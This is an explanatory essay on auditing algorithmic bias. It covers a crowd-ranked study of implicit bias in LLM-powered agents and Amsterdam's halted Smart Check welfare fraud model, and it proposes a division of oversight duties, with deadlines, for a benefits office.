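Thousands of users might notice biases that a small team would never think to test for. In *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026) studied which biases members of the public would want investigated in AI agents, which make choices and carry out tasks for a user.

The researchers first built an atlas of biased choices. They took everyday activities from a US government survey of how people spend their time, and had a language model, GPT-5.4, write a scenario with two reasonable options for each. The same model then played 20 characters from each group, with groups defined by race, gender identity or political ideology, and chose an option for each character. A scenario went into the atlas if the groups' choices differed by more than chance would easily explain and two researchers found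 no fault with it.

This produced 506 cases, from ordering lunch to caring for a feverish child. The researchers were searching for bias and could rewrite a situation up to three times if no difference appeared, so the number does not show how common bias is. Some of the differences may also be due to chance. But when the researchers repeated 306 of the cases with two other companies' models, the groups' choices fell in broadly the same order in over 90% of them.

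Small differences like these could affect someone who relies on an agent. In 20 cases that offered a formal and an informal way to communicate, Native American and Pacific Islander characters chose the formal one 40% of the time, compared with 57% for white, Black and Asian characters. Alexander and colleagues point out that a user whose agent texts people instead of filing forms will have fewer records to use in a later appeal or complaint.

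The researchers then asked 500 US adults to choose which case in a pair deserved priority for review, and collected 8,010 choices. When different people saw the same pair, they agreed only 52.9% of the time, barely more than the 50% expected by chance. But the combined choices placed 36 cases clearly above average and 34 clearly below.

People prioritized higher-stakes decisions and cases in which every character from a group had chosen the same option. The size of the gap mattered only for political ideology. The area of life explained just 6% of the differences in priority, so an auditor who looks only at areas such as hiring and health care would miss many cases that people consider important.

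Cases about gender identity received the lowest priority, even when the model had made every member of a group act the same way. One case, in which every non-binary character made their own name tag instead of taking a printed one, ranked 276th out of 306. Non-binary characters chose the more private option in many unrelated situations, a pattern that portrays a varied group as wary of other people.

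The participants' explanations suggest one reason why such cases ranked low, although the study does not establish the cause. People tended to dismiss differences they found realistic, and some found the name tag choice believable, so a crowd may take a familiar stereotype as a fact about the group. Participants mentioned stereotyping or racism in 21% of comments on race cases but only 7% of those on gender identity cases. A few rejected the idea of non-binary people.

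Alexander and colleagues recommend using such rankings to guide investigations, keeping a record of minority views, and deliberately including the communities concerned. The benefits office could invite the public to report suspected patterns. It should not let a vote decide which reports to investigate, because most voters will not belong to the affected group. If three members of a small community report the same problem, someone should read the files.

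### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried much of this with a real welfare system. Lighthouse Reports, *MIT Technology Review* and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw* published an investigation of it in June 2025. The full article is available from the Pulitzer Center as *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

Caseworkers in Amsterdam read each welfare application and send suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records or visit people's homes unannounced. Investigators find nothing wrong in more than half of these cases. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model that would take over the first screening. The city wanted to investigate fewer people while finding a higher share of applications with errors. The model used 15 facts about an applicant, such as assets and past benefits, but not gender, nationality or age. The city trained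 it on 3,400 earlier investigations.

The city's data protection officer, its personal data commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project, but the Participation Council, whose 15 members included benefit recipients and advocates, did not. City staff first presented the plan to the council in autumn 2021. After the council commented, the city reduced the number of variables and dropped age. The city went ahead with the experiment even though the council called for an end to it in March 2022, arguing that it affected citizens' fundamental rights and was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

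In May 2022 Amsterdam tested its welfare fraud model on recent applications. Investigators rechecked the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the results for the first version.

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
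| Flagged, among those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The city chose to equalise the measure in the second row because it wanted to spread needless investigations evenly. By that measure, non-Dutch applicants were 1.3 times as likely to be investigated needlessly. The figure is 1.7 in the third row, which excludes people who did need investigating. The last row shows a disparity in the opposite direction.

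The city also tested its caseworkers for bias, which organisations rarely do. The caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, while the model was more likely to wrongly flag men and people without Dutch nationality.

The data scientists then reweighted the training data. Among past applicants who had needed investigating, they gave more weight to those with a Western nationality and less to those with a non-Western nationality. They did the opposite among applicants who had not needed it. In the reweighted data, non-Western nationality was therefore associated with fewer problems than in the real records. Reweighting almost removed the gap in wrongful flags between the two groups, and in internal tests the model was 20% more accurate than the caseworkers. But Lighthouse Reports found that the correction had widened another gap, between full-time parents and everyone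 else.

Smart Check then screened nearly 1,600 real applications in a 2023 pilot. The city had planned a substantial human check, according to *Researchworthiness*, the system's entry in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register. One employee would check whether a flagged application deserved investigation, a second would investigate it and a third would make the final decision. Staff also received instructions on automation bias.

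The model flagged more people than the caseworkers had and was no better at finding applications with problems. The bias had also reversed, with women now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals more likely than others. Lighthouse Reports suggests that the threshold for a flag was too low, because over half of the training cases had needed investigating, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of real applicants. That would explain the extra flags, but not the reversed bias.

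With so few applications, chance may explain part of the gap between women and men. If the pilot had included 800 of each, and the model had wrongly flagged 15% of the men and 18.3% of the women, the gap would be about 1.8 standard errors. The project manager wanted another year or so of testing. But the city could not be confident that the model did not discriminate, and in November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. He later told the city council that he would have found it very hard to justify a system with so much bias.

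Several safeguards contributed. The Participation Council improved the model but could not stop it. The city's comparison between groups revealed the reversed bias, and an official accountable to elected members acted on it. The journalists later found that the pilot had also wrongly flagged parents more often, a difference the city had not tested for. They could find this because the city ran their tests on its own data and gave them only the totals, which protected applicants' privacy. However, the journalists had to trust those totals, and the city could not exactly reproduce some of its own results.

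Amsterdam then went back to screening by caseworkers, which its own analysis had found to be biased. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but had postponed it several times by the time the investigation appeared. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, called the outcome "a bit like no decision".

### Cost, delay, capture and scattered responsibility

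Cost is one of the main objections to proposals like Green's and Laux's, and the Amsterdam case helps to test it. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000 on Smart Check, plus €35,000 for Deloitte's contract, and one council member thought the money could have paid for more personal contact with residents. The city might have saved some of it by debating the principle before building the model, as in Green's first stage. Outside scrutiny can also take fairly little time. If two people each review the same 100 files from the benefits office to investigate a gap, at 45 minutes per file, the work takes 150 hours in total, compared with about 1,540 hours a year for a second reviewer.

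Delay is a more serious objection. If a new system is better than the old process, applicants suffer while officials hold hearings. If several bodies must agree to stop a bad system, then at a catch rate of 30% the benefits office will wrongly refuse about 88 honest applicants in each month of discussion. An office should therefore need wide agreement to start using a model, but one person should be able to pause it.

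A council vote might not have prevented Smart Check's failure. Elisabeth IJmker, a member of Amsterdam's city council, complained that the council learned of the project only in the month the pilot was due to begin, and was not asked to vote. If it had voted then, it might well have approved the model, because test results showed that the bias between nationalities had almost disappeared. The reversed bias appeared only in live use. A council would do better to approve a limited trial and decide in advance which results would end it.

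The third objection is capture, in which overseers come to serve the organisation they oversee. Laux's rotation of auditors helps, but outsiders often depend on the organisation for information, as the journalists in Amsterdam did. A public vote can also fail a small group if most voters believe the stereotype about it. A representative of the group therefore needs the right to demand an investigation, whatever the majority thinks.

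Green worries that blame falls on the person with the least power, but adding overseers creates the opposite risk, that nobody takes responsibility. A reviewer may pass a doubtful file because an auditor will check the system, while the auditor assumes the reviewers are catching the errors. Laux's principle of limited powers can make this worse, because a problem may fall outside each overseer's powers. An organisation can reduce the risk by giving each duty to one named person or panel, with a deadline, and making one person answerable for oversight as a whole.

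### Who does what in the benefits office, and by when

The benefits office could divide the duties as follows. The deadlines are suggestions, and a larger organisation might need longer ones.

| Duty | Who holds it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Report a suspected pattern | Any reviewer, applicant, adviser or member of the participation council | At any time |
| Compare the groups' figures | The analyst | Ten days after the end of each month |
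| Pause one type of flag for a week | Any reviewer, or the analyst after an alarm | The same day |
| Extend or end the pause | A named manager | Before the week is over |
| Judge whether the gap is justified | A panel of a specialist in benefit rules, someone who knows the group and a person from outside the office | Four weeks after the report or alarm |
| Keep, change or stop the model | The director | One week after the panel's findings |
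| Reopen past refusals | The head of appeals | Three months after the decision |
| Answer in public | The city official responsible for benefits | The next city council meeting |
| Check that all this happened | An auditor whom the city council appoints for three years | Once a year |

Suppose a reviewer reports the employment contract that the model misreads. At a catch rate of 30%, the office wrongly refuses about 29 people a month because of this misreading. If nobody could pause the flag, about 34 more honest applicants would be refused benefits in the five weeks before the director's decision. A pause stops those refusals on the day of the report. The office may pay some irregular claims during the pause, so the manager has to reconsider it within a week.

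The panel judges the evidence but does not run the office. The director can reject its findings but must explain why in writing. The participation council receives the findings and can ask the panel to look again. The office also sends its yearly figures by group to the national equality body, which can compare them with complaints from other cities.

Reopening past refusals is easy to neglect once the model works properly. If the fault lasted a year, 350 honest applicants went without their benefits. At an appeal rate of 4%, only 14 of them would come forward, so the head of appeals has to search the records for that contract and contact the others.

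If the director stops the model, the office also needs a deadline for the analyst to test whatever replaces it, even if people will make the decisions alone. Amsterdam had found bias in its caseworkers' screening but did not set and keep such a deadline.

The office should decide in advance what happens when someone misses a deadline. If the manager or the director does not decide in time, the type of flag stays paused, and the analyst informs the city official directly.
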